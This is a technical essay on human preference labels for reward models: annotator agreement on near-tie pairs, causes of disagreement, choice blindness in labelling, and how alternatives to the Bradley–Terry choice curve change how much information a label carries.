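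In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied "deep research" systems, which search the scientific literature and write long reports. They paid five experts to rank reports from three systems at a time, a task that took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts judged each comparison, and the researchers converted the rankings into pairs.

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
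|---|---|
| Two most distinct (ranked first and last) | 73.1% |
| Three distinct (high, middle and low) | 64.1% |
| Three best | 57.0% |
| Two best | 55.3% |
| All six | 55.0% |

Agreement was 18 percentage points higher for the most distinct systems than for the two best. But if the six systems appeared equally often, each pair had only about 40 comparisons, which gives that difference a margin of error of around 21 points. Agreement on the two best systems was also no lower than the average for all six.

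The low rates partly reflect the scoring rule. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They write that giving half credit in such cases raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%, but half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, even if every disagreement involved a tie. The 82.9% figure would fit full credit. If Hwang and colleagues gave full credit, the experts picked opposite winners on only about 17% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

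Human agreement does not always rise as the gap between responses widens. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. The researchers grouped the pairs by the difference between the scores an AI judge had given the arguments earlier. People agreed with each other on 58.4% of pairs with small gaps, 51.5% with medium gaps and 58.3% with large gaps. Perhaps people differ so much in what persuades them that quality differences hardly affect agreement. The AI judge's gaps may also be a poor guide to the gaps people perceive, since its choices correlated only moderately (0.49) with the share of people preferring each argument.

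How annotators read can also indicate a hard choice. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others significantly more often, while re-reading was more common among those who agreed. There was no overall bias towards the first or second response. This is weak evidence against the concern that undecided annotators choose by position, although averaging could hide a bias limited to the closest pairs.

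### When closeness and agreement come from the same labels

It is tempting to call a pair close if its votes are split and then report that people agree less on close pairs. This result would appear even if all pairs were identical. Suppose five annotators toss a fair coin for each pair, so that every pair is an exact tie:

| Vote | Share of pairs | Agreement among the five | Chance that a sixth annotator sides with the majority |
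|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 62.5% | 40% | 50% |
| 4–1 | 31.25% | 60% | 50% |
| 5–0 | 6.25% | 100% | 50% |

Agreement among the five annotators rises from 40% to 100% even though there is no real difference between the pairs. The sixth annotator's labels show this because they were not used to sort the pairs.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tests annotator agreement on HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset in which annotators record which response they prefer and how strongly, from 1 to 3. The researchers held out one annotator at a time, kept the cases where all the others preferred the same response, and grouped these cases by the others' average strength. The held-out annotator agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when that average was at most 1.5, and 100% of the time when it was higher. When the researchers instead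 reused the annotations that had produced the combined label, agreement was 100% at every strength, so the small difference between weak and strong preferences did not show up.

Holding out a vote removes the direct circularity, but the figures are still far higher than in the other studies. One reason is that it leaves out most votes on divided pairs. If three annotators split 2–1, holding out either member of the majority leaves two people who disagree, so only the dissenter's vote counts, whereas a unanimous pair contributes all three votes. The published totals fit this pattern exactly, with 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones.

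About 95% of the pairs were still unanimous, which suggests that someone had already removed the contentious ones. None of the 3,929 held-out votes in the two stronger groups went against the others. By contrast, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, used the complete annotations of the earlier HelpSteer2 dataset and found strong preferences in opposite directions on 15% of pairs. They note that the original public version of HelpSteer2 excludes pairs with high disagreement. A similar filter on HelpSteer3 would explain the perfect scores, which would then be weak evidence that the annotators were reliable.

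The other studies separate closeness from agreement to different degrees. Stiennon and colleagues based their groups on where the summaries came from, so the labels cannot affect them. The AI scores in *STATe-of-Thoughts* are also separate from the human labels. Hwang and colleagues ranked the systems by the same experts' preferences, which is circular in principle, but each rank combines judgments on many questions, so a chance disagreement on one would hardly change it.

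Zhao and colleagues' painting data would allow a cleaner test, because closeness can be measured without the comparison labels. The experts rated every painting on its own from 1 to 5, then compared pairs two days later, so the difference between two paintings' ratings can serve as the measure. An expert's personal taste would affect both their ratings and their comparisons, but using only the other experts' ratings would avoid that. The researchers plan to release the individual judgments, so anyone could run this analysis.

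Using the same labels to measure both closeness and disagreement exaggerates the link between them. A noisy separate measure of closeness understates the link, because some of the pairs it classes as close are really far apart. The true strength of the link probably lies between the two estimates.

### Three causes of disagreement

Annotators may disagree because each person's choices vary from one time to the next, because they have stable but different preferences, or because someone was careless. These causes can produce the same agreement rate. In the table below, all three groups of annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model except when they are careless.

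| Cause | How the group chooses | Labels for the first response | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency within a person | Everyone has a gap of 1 | 73% | 61% | 61% |
| Stable differences between people | 75.5% have a gap of 3 towards the first response, 24.5% a gap of 3 towards the second | 73% | 61% | 91% |
| Careless error | Everyone has a gap of 3, but 49% of labels are random clicks | 73% | 61% | 61% |

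Asking the same annotators again identifies stable differences in preference, since annotators with such differences nearly always repeat their choice. It does not distinguish inconsistent annotators from those who make careless errors at random. Adding pairs in which one response is obviously better to everyone would separate these two groups, because the careless group would still get about a quarter of them wrong and the inconsistent group almost none. In label-noise terms, the careless group has a flip rate of about 25%, and the other two groups have a flip rate of zero.

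The painting study allows a rough test of whether the experts' tastes have stable differences. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the comparisons. If they had the same preferences and differed only through the inconsistency seen in their repeated pairs, all five should have agreed on at least 52%. That figure assumes every expert was as inconsistent as the least consistent one, who gave the same answer on 78.3% of repeated pairs. The shortfall suggests that their tastes differ. The argument would fail if remembering their earlier answers had raised the experts' repeat rates by several points.

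Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern among their experts. One expert's overall rankings mostly followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. When experts weigh criteria differently, buying more labels would give a more precise estimate of how many people hold each view, but it would not make the experts agree.

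*Diverging Preferences* has the most direct evidence that disagreement extends well beyond close pairs. Zhang and colleagues studied about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, each labelled by four annotators, and about 12,000 from HelpSteer2, each labelled by three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had a strong preference. This excludes pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Even so, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs counted as diverging. Annotators had strong preferences in both directions on 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

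The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed, and allowed several causes per pair:

| Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

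MultiPref annotators also often differed over refusals. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. An annotator who wants a quick answer and one who wants a thorough answer could both find this choice easy and still disagree.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. That seems plausible, but they inferred the causes from the responses. Repeated labels from the same annotators would be a stronger test, because an annotator might choose differently on another day. In HelpSteer2, annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between the scores as the preference, so inconsistent use of the scale could look like a difference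 in taste.

When a pair divides annotators, a single reward model can wrongly score it as a tie. If half of the annotators have a gap of 2 in one direction and half have a gap of 2 in the other, the labels split 50–50. A model fitted to the pooled labels would estimate a gap near zero, and uncertainty sampling would keep selecting the pair for labelling. Each annotator would repeat their choice 79% of the time, but two randomly chosen annotators would agree only 50% of the time.

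One person's labels can also be inconsistent for several reasons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research to distinguish two. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. If someone picks the same response in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues count that as a weak preference, which can be worth training on, but a non-attitude gives a reward model nothing to learn. They expect stable preferences to be more common when one response is clearly better, so non-attitudes and constructed preferences are probably more common in close pairs.

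Consistent answers can also be misleading. If one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both may score high on a retest and still disagree with each other. Their disagreement would come from the instructions, and clearer instructions might remove it.

Inconsistent annotators' errors do not always cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. So the inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction, at least in these data, which are harm ratings rather than comparisons between close responses.

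It is harder to tell how much disagreement comes from carelessness. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. Not all of these were necessarily careless, and some careless answers will have passed the checks. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, agreement between researchers rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. Discussion can reveal mistakes, but it can also pressure someone into giving up a real preference, so the increase is weak evidence about whether the original disagreements were mistakes or real differences in preference.

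### Annotators who miss a swapped choice

Psychologists use the term choice blindness for people's failure to notice that their choice has been swapped for the option they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether this happens in preference labelling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected response under a heading that said the participant had chosen it as the better one, and asked why.

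Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%. Thirty-nine of the 50 never objected at all. Their written reasons give a more mixed picture:

| What the explanation contained | Number of trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit objection to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
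| Only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

Some participants praised the content of a response they had just rejected. One chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then, after the swap, praised the factually wrong alternative for its "specific and accurate information". But in over a third of trials, the explanation matched the original choice even though the person did not object. Those participants seem to have remembered something of what they preferred, or may have thought the page had made a mistake not worth reporting. AI models did the initial coding of the explanations, so the exact shares are less certain than the number of objections.

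The experiment undermines the use of written explanations as a quality check, because annotators can write a fluent reason for a choice they never made. The 91% non-detection rate is not an error rate for labels, since participants' first clicks recorded their actual choices and ordinary labelling does not swap them afterwards. The justification page also showed only one response, whereas many labelling tools keep both in view.

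The human experiment also does not show that people miss more swaps on close pairs. Wu compared strong and weak preferences only for AI judges, which accepted a false account of their choice more often when the preference was weak. The test excluded pairs with nearly identical wording, where a swap would presumably be hardest to notice.

The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs. If everyone shared the same rewards and every pair had the same reward gap, this agreement rate would correspond to a gap of only about 0.7. People may have disagreed on some pairs because their preferences differ rather than because the responses were close, but the labels were this unpredictable even though no selection rule favoured near-ties.

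## Whether Bradley–Terry noise holds near a tie, and what a label is worth if it does not

The Bradley–Terry model assumes constant noise in how good each response seems to the annotator, and it still predicts noisier labels on close pairs than on lopsided ones. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the annotator's impression of a response as its reward plus a random error, and the annotator picks the response with the stronger impression. The errors have the same spread for every response, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.8 units of reward on every pair. The variance of the label, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 at a tie to 0.045 at a gap of 3. A common objection, that the model assumes constant noise even though close pairs get noisier labels, confuses the spread of the errors with the variance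 of the label.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts low agreement on close pairs, so evidence against it would have to show that the choice curve has a different shape. At a gap of 0.5, for example, the model predicts that 62% of labels favour the better response. If the true share were still 50%, the model would be wrong, and labels on such pairs would be worth much less than the selection rules assume.

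### The information in one label under any choice curve

Suppose the probability of preferring the first response is g(Δ), where g is any smooth increasing curve. The log-likelihood of one label y is

y log g(Δ) + (1 − y) log(1 − g(Δ)).

Its derivative with respect to Δ is

g′(Δ)(y − g(Δ)) / [g(Δ)(1 − g(Δ))],

and the Fisher information is the variance of this derivative. The label itself has variance g(1 − g), so the information about the gap is

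w(Δ) = g′(Δ)² / [g(Δ)(1 − g(Δ))].

For the logistic curve, g′ equals g(1 − g), so the formula reduces to the usual weight σ′(Δ). For any other curve, w replaces σ′ in the information matrix.

In any model with no bias towards either response, g is ½ at a tie, so a label there is a fair coin toss and its information is 4g′(0)². The models differ in the slope g′(0), which is how quickly g moves away from ½ as the gap opens, and this slope determines how informative labels on close pairs are.

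One theoretical argument for close pairs depends on this slope. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, bound the error in an estimated gap by the error in the estimated probability divided by p(1 − p). This divisor is largest at a tie, so they recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards. But p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic curve, and elsewhere in the paper they let annotators' accuracy be any increasing function of the gap. For a general curve g, the divisor would be its slope, g′. If g is flat at a gap of zero, the same argument becomes a reason to avoid ties.

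The table gives the information in one label under Bradley–Terry and seven alternatives, for gaps of zero or more.

| Choice curve | Δ = 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry: σ(Δ) | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| 10% random flips: 0.1 + 0.8σ(Δ) | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.115 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| Flips clustered at ties: flip rate ½e^(−Δ) | 0 | 0.029 | 0.192 | 0.143 | 0.066 |
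| Indifference up to a gap of 0.5, then σ(Δ − 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.149 | 0.070 |
| Noisy threshold, coin toss when undecided | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.110 | 0.061 |
| Noisy threshold, ties recorded | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.273 | 0.208 | 0.113 |
| Doubled noise scale: σ(Δ/2) | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| Shift of 0.5 towards one position, averaged over both orders | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.192 | 0.110 | 0.049 |

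### Random flips and flips that cluster at ties

Suppose annotators choose as Bradley–Terry predicts, but 10% of their labels are reversed. The curve becomes g = 0.9σ + 0.1(1 − σ) = 0.1 + 0.8σ, and its slope is 0.8σ′. At a tie, the information is 4 × (0.8 × 0.25)² = 0.16. At a gap of 2, σ is 0.881, so g is 0.805, the slope is 0.084, and the information is 0.084² / (0.805 × 0.195) = 0.045.

These flips remove 36% of the information at a tie, 57% at a gap of 2 and 76% at a gap of 3. Labels at wide gaps lose more because their information comes from how rarely annotators choose the worse response. At a gap of 3, annotators choose it in 5% of labels without flips and 14% with them, and most of the 14% are errors unrelated to the gap. Uniform flips therefore make close pairs more informative relative to wide ones. A label at a gap of 2 carries 42% as much information as a label at a tie without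 flips, and 28% as much with them.

Careless clicking has the same effect. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models annotators as either following the ideal choice probabilities or labelling at random. If 20% of labels are random, half of those match the ideal choice by chance, so the curve is the same as with a 10% flip rate.

Label flips on an exact tie can't be detected from the data, because each response is still preferred half the time. Their effect appears only in how steeply the preference probability changes with the score gap between responses, and measuring that requires pairs with different gaps.

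Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that a constant flip rate is unrealistic because the chance of an error depends on what the annotator is reading. They keep Bradley–Terry as the model of intended preferences and add a separate flip probability for each pair. A logistic regression predicts this probability from the lengths of the responses, the probability the language model assigns to their wording, and the estimated rewards. In their training method, a label's weight falls to zero when its flip probability is 0.5. At a tie, such a label also gives no information about the gap if its flip probability doesn't depend on the gap.

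As an extreme example of flips clustering at ties, suppose the flip rate is ½e^(−|Δ|), which is 50% at a tie, 18% at a gap of 1 and 2.5% at a gap of 3. The curve is then flat at a gap of zero, so labels on exact ties carry no information. The information peaks near a gap of 1.2. There the flip rate is 0.151, g is 0.688 and the slope is 0.205, so the formula gives 0.205² / (0.688 × 0.312), or about 0.196.

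Close pairs take far more labels to resolve than they would under Bradley–Terry. At a gap of 0.2, 50.9% of labels favour the better response, compared with 55% under Bradley–Terry. Separating the share from 50% by two standard errors takes about 12,000 labels, compared with about 400 under Bradley–Terry.

At gaps of 2 and 3, this annotator makes more errors than Bradley–Terry predicts, yet the labels carry more information about the gap than Bradley–Terry labels would. This is because the flip rate falls as the gap grows, so the share of labels favouring the better response rises faster with the gap. An analyst can use this information only if they know how the flip rate depends on the gap. Fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would bias the learned reward.

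The two kinds of flip have opposite effects on the four example pairs used earlier to compare selection rules. Each score below is the information about the gap multiplied by the squared length of the feature difference. The D-criterion uses this product when the earlier labels measured both features equally well.

| Pair | Gap | Bradley–Terry | 10% random flips | Flips clustered at ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
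| Near-duplicate | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
| Trade-off | 0.2 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Clear win | 2.4 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Walkover | 4.0 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

If flips are random, the trade-off's lead over the clear win grows from five times to nine. If flips cluster at ties, the trade-off drops behind both the clear win and the walkover. Choosing a design therefore requires knowing how the flip rate varies with the gap, as well as its average.

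### Indifference and tie models

Annotators may be unable to perceive small differences. In the simplest model of this, every annotator chooses at random when the true gap is below 0.5. Labels on those pairs are worthless, however many are collected, and the most informative pairs have gaps just above 0.5. A sharp threshold is implausible, though, because people's perceptions vary from one occasion to the next.

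Rao and Kupper's 1967 model allows for this variation. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain, the annotator perceives the gap with random error and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold α. The probabilities are

P(first wins) = σ(Δ − α), P(second wins) = σ(−Δ − α),

and a tie takes the rest. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which corresponds to α = log 3, or about 1.1.

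If the labelling tool forbids ties and undecided annotators toss a coin, the choice curve is the average of σ(Δ − α) and σ(Δ + α). With α = log 3, a label at a tie carries 0.141 units of information and a label at a gap of 1 carries almost exactly as much, so there is little reason to prefer the closest pairs. If the threshold α is wider, the closest pairs are a poor choice. With α = 3, annotators would be undecided on about 90% of exact ties, and a label at a gap of 3 would carry about ten times as much information as one at a tie.

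Recording the ties recovers much of the loss. With three possible outcomes, the information is the sum of p′²/p over the outcomes. At an exact tie with α = log 3, each response has a 0.25 probability of winning, with a slope of magnitude 0.1875, and the probability of a tie has slope zero. The information is therefore 2 × 0.1875² / 0.25 = 0.281, twice the value when ties are settled by coin toss. It also exceeds the 0.25 from annotators who always follow their slightest impression, because a decided label now also shows that the perceived difference was large.

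Davidson's 1970 model starts from a different principle, Luce's choice axiom, under which the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the two rewards. The formulas are

P(first wins) = e^(Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + 2ν), P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + 2ν),

where ν controls how common ties are. Among decided labels, the first response wins with probability σ(Δ), exactly as in Bradley–Terry. A developer who discards ties can then fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the remaining labels. Under Rao and Kupper's model with α = log 3, discarding ties would make small gaps look about 1.5 times their true size.

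When ν = 1, equally good responses again tie half the time, and the model is equivalent to making two independent Bradley–Terry choices at half the gap and declaring a tie if they disagree. If the annotator settles each tie with a coin toss, the choice curve becomes σ(Δ/2), which is Bradley–Terry with a doubled noise scale. Binary labels therefore can't distinguish an annotator who is often undecided from one who is always decided but noisier, though adding a tie button can.

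Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted these models to 1.37 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. With one tie parameter for all pairs of chatbots, both models had errors above 10% on tie outcomes. Letting the parameter vary between pairs reduced these errors by a factor of about 100. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because one version they highlight has 2,580 tie parameters for 3,455 pairs. Still, the simple models' errors suggest that the difference in average quality between two chatbots does not determine how often people declare a tie. Two equally good chatbots may tie often if they give nearly the same answers, but rarely if they have different strengths.

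A "no preference" vote can also mean that the annotator noticed a real difference between the responses but did not care about it. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) rewrites Davidson's model as two steps, in which a judge first decides whether a difference is worth mentioning and then chooses a direction. In that paper's data, the absence of a choice reflects lack of salience as much as similarity.

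Equal ratings do not prove indifference either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that when two responses had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Chance could explain part of this, since three annotators choosing at random would all agree a quarter of the time. The rest suggests that direct comparison picks up differences that a five-point scale misses, so any zone of indifference is probably narrower than one rating point.

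Tie labels can also change how a close pair affects training. Chen and colleagues built near-ties for machine translation by generating 32 translations of each sentence and taking the two with the closest scores on an automatic quality measure. Performance fell when ordinary DPO used these pairs with the slightly better translation labelled as the winner. Versions of DPO based on the two tie models used the same pairs, labelled as ties, without this loss. Results were similar for summarisation. An algorithm chose the ties in both tasks, so the experiments don't show how well people would use a tie button.

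Graded scales extend the same idea. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns several thresholds from the data, so that a larger perceived difference moves the label from "about equal" to "slightly better" and upwards. With one symmetric pair of thresholds, this is Rao and Kupper's model. If annotators could report the perceived difference exactly, one label would carry ⅓ of a unit of information at every gap. That is a third more than a binary label carries at a tie, and over seven times as much as a binary label carries at a gap of 3. Good graded labels would therefore reduce the advantage of close pairs, if annotators use the scale consistently.

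### Noise that varies between annotators and pairs

With a noise scale s, the choice curve is σ(Δ/s) and the information is σ′(Δ/s)/s². Doubling the noise scale from 1 to 2 removes three quarters of the information at a tie but only about a sixth at a gap of 3. At a gap of 4, the noisier label is more informative (0.026 against 0.018). A careful annotator almost always picks the better response at that gap, so the label gives little information about the gap's size, while a noisier annotator's occasional errors help to measure it.

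*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) applies the extension mentioned earlier, in which each annotator has their own noise scale. It fits an offset and a slope for each clinician who judged answers to questions about mental healthcare. It uses these parameters to reduce noise during fitting and leaves them out of the final preference probabilities.

When annotators have different noise scales, their pooled labels appear to fit Bradley–Terry near a tie but not at wide gaps. Suppose half of the annotators choose the better response with probability σ(1.8Δ) and the other half with probability σ(0.2Δ). The average slope at zero is 0.25, the same as for a single Bradley–Terry annotator, but at a gap of 3 only 82% of the pooled labels favour the better response, instead of 95%. Recording who gave each label makes the labels more informative. At a tie, the average information per label is 0.41 if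 the analyst knows each annotator's noise scale and 0.25 if the labels are anonymous.

The noise in a comparison can be smaller when the two responses are near-duplicates. Ameli and colleagues let the errors in people's impressions of two chatbots be correlated, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. The same formula makes sense for two responses to one prompt. If both contain the same long explanation, any error an annotator makes in judging that explanation affects both impressions equally and cancels out in the comparison.

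The effect could be large. Suppose the error in each impression is normally distributed with variance 1. If the errors are independent, their difference has variance 2, and at a gap of 0.2 about 56% of labels favour the better response. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 0.2 and the share rises to 67%. A label at a tie also becomes ten times as informative. Similar wording can therefore make a small difference in reward easier to detect, as in the earlier example of a single wrong digit.

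Trade-off pairs are likely to have more noise. If annotators weight accuracy and readability differently, they disagree more as the responses differ more on those features. In the extreme case, the noise scale s is proportional to the length of the feature difference z. The information in a tie depends on ‖z‖²/s², which is then the same for every pair, so the 400-fold advantage calculated earlier for a trade-off over a near-duplicate disappears. Some advantage probably remains in practice, because inattention and misreading add noise even when two responses are nearly identical.

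### A preference for one position

Annotators may lean towards whichever response appears first. If this adds a constant b to the gap Δ, the choice curve is σ(Δ + b) and the information is σ′(Δ + b). The labels are most random when the second response is better by b. A moderate shift loses little information. With b = 0.5, annotators choose the first response on 62% of exact ties, but the information there is 0.235, compared with a maximum of 0.25.

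The shift matters more as a source of bias. With b = 0.5, if the second response is better by 0.2, the labels will look as if the first were better by 0.3. Showing each response first in half of the comparisons cancels this bias on average, and recording the order lets the analyst estimate b along with the rewards.

The evidence from human annotators points to a small average position effect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points, which would correspond to a shift of about 0.1 in the Bradley–Terry gap if every pair were a tie. The paper adds that stronger models may have produced more of the second responses, in which case some of the difference reflects quality. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how people and AI judges evaluate answers in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the order reversed. People gave the same verdict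 more than 90% of the time on average. Agreement that high would correspond to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 3, so most of the pairs were probably easy, and the result provides little evidence about position effects on near-ties.

Order effects seem likely to be strongest on close pairs, and AI judges show this pattern. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), GPT-4 often changed its verdict when the two responses were swapped if their scores differed by at most one point, but was fairly stable if they differed by three or more. A constant shift would also produce this pattern. With b = 0.5, moving a response from second to first place raises its chance of winning by 24 percentage points at a tie but by only 5 at a gap of 3, so more reversals on close pairs do not prove that the shift is larger there.

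Annotators may choose by position only when they can't tell two responses apart, as suggested earlier, which would be a more serious problem. If the order is random and nobody records it, this habit has the same effect on the labels as a coin toss, including the flat stretch at zero. Recording the order would reveal the habit as an excess of first-position choices on close pairs.

### Why one pair cannot separate the gap from the noise

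If 73% of labels favour the first response, the gap divided by the noise scale is about 1. The gap and the noise scale could both be 1, or both be 2. More labels on the same pair would measure the 73% more precisely but would not separate these cases. Flipped labels add another ambiguity. With a noise scale of 1, a share of 68.5% fits either a gap of 1 with 10% of labels flipped or a gap of 0.78 with none flipped.

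*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a longer version of Sun and colleagues' paper, calculates what this means for label quality. If the gaps, divided by the noise scale, are normally distributed with variance 1, about 67.5% of labels favour the better response, rising to 84.3% if the variance is 10. Better annotators and more varied responses can raise the share of correct labels by the same amount, so that share alone can't show which one a dataset has.

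Features shared between pairs can help separate the noise scale from the reward gap. Suppose two pairs from different prompts have the same feature difference z, so a linear reward model gives them the same gap. If labels split 73–27 on the first pair and 62–38 on the second, the second must have about twice the noise scale. This inference depends on the reward model being right. A feature such as readability might matter less for the second prompt, which would make its gap smaller and leave its noise unchanged.

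Labels on a near-tie carry almost no information about the pair's noise scale, for the same reason that they carry little about the overall scale of the rewards. Even if we knew the gap was exactly 0.2, we would need about 400 labels to estimate a noise scale of 1 to within a factor of about 1.6 (one standard error). Evidence that close pairs are unusually noisy has to come from other pairs or from another kind of label.

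#### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues use a second kind of label to separate rewards from noise. Their model gives each response a mean reward r and a spread s, and the probability of preferring the first response is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. They prove that comparisons alone cannot determine the scale, because multiplying every r and every s by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They therefore add two anchor labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂.

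Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal scores of the two probabilities, meaning the values at which Φ equals them. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 2 for "good". If 84% of judgments place a response above 0 and 16% place it above 2, the normal scores are 1 and −1, so the response has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If the shares for another response are 69% and 31%, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so it has the same mean but a spread of 2. Direct comparisons of the two would split 50–50, so you could not detect the difference in spread from them.

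The method improved accuracy on four datasets where annotators disagree. When a model of about 3 billion parameters was trained on MultiPref, the versions with anchors scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better response. Bradley–Terry scored 71.7%, and the model with variable spread but no anchors scored 73.2%. On a second benchmark, however, one of the anchored versions scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

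It is less clear that the anchored model learned how noisy human judgments are. The anchor labels came from AI reward models and AI judges, with thresholds set at two quantiles of their scores. These labels are fixed for each response, so the learned spread must partly reflect how poorly the model predicts the AI's score. The extra AI supervision could also explain some of the gain in accuracy. Asking several people whether each response is acceptable or good would test the idea better, but would add to the cost of labelling.

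*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes another option, which is to ask people which of two preferences is stronger. This could distinguish two pairs that both split 73–27, one with a small gap and little noise and the other with a large gap and a lot of noise. The answers would order the gaps without measuring the noise. In the main experiments, the answers came from differences between AI scores, so it remains uncertain how reliably people can make such judgments.

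### Testing the curve with repeated labels

Comparisons among three responses can reveal the shape of the choice curve because their reward gaps must add up. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, A must be better than C by 2. Unrelated pairs lack this constraint, so stretching the rewards can compensate for bending the curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, uses the constraint to show when preferences determine rewards even though the curve is unknown. If the responses are varied enough, the only way to stretch the gaps while preserving their sums is to multiply them all by a constant. His condition requires small gaps next to gaps of every other size, so a dataset with only wide gaps would not satisfy it.

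Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a label, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the gap. We can therefore test the model by checking whether the log-odds for A against B and for B against C add up to those for A against C. The table shows the result when the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1.

| True choice curve | Share for A over B, and for B over C | Bradley–Terry prediction for A over C | Actual share for A over C |
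|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 10% random flips | 68.5% | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| Flips clustered at ties | 64.6% | 76.9% | 82.9% |

Random flips lower the actual share below the prediction, while flips clustered at ties raise it above. Detecting the clustered flips at two standard errors would take about 460 labels on each of the three pairs, and detecting the random flips would take about 3,300. Combining many triples would spread these labels over more prompts, but the total would still be large.

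A longer chain is better for finding a zone of indifference. Suppose researchers write six versions of an answer, each slightly better than the last, and 73% of people prefer the final version to the first. Under Bradley–Terry with equal steps, about 55% should prefer each version to the one before it. If small differences are imperceptible, labels should split 50–50 at each step. About 400 labels across the five steps would separate 55% from 50% by two standard errors. The steps need not be equal, because under Bradley–Terry their log-odds should add up to the log-odds of preferring the final version to the first.

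Differences between people can make such a test fail even if every individual follows Bradley–Terry. With the mixture of careful and careless annotators described above, 70% would prefer the better response at a gap of 1. The additive rule would then predict 85% at a gap of 2, but the mixture would produce 79%. Testing individuals separately would avoid this problem, but each person would have to judge the same pair many times, and people remember pairs they have seen repeatedly. A failed test on pooled labels is still useful to a developer who trains on pooled labels, but it does not show why the rule failed.

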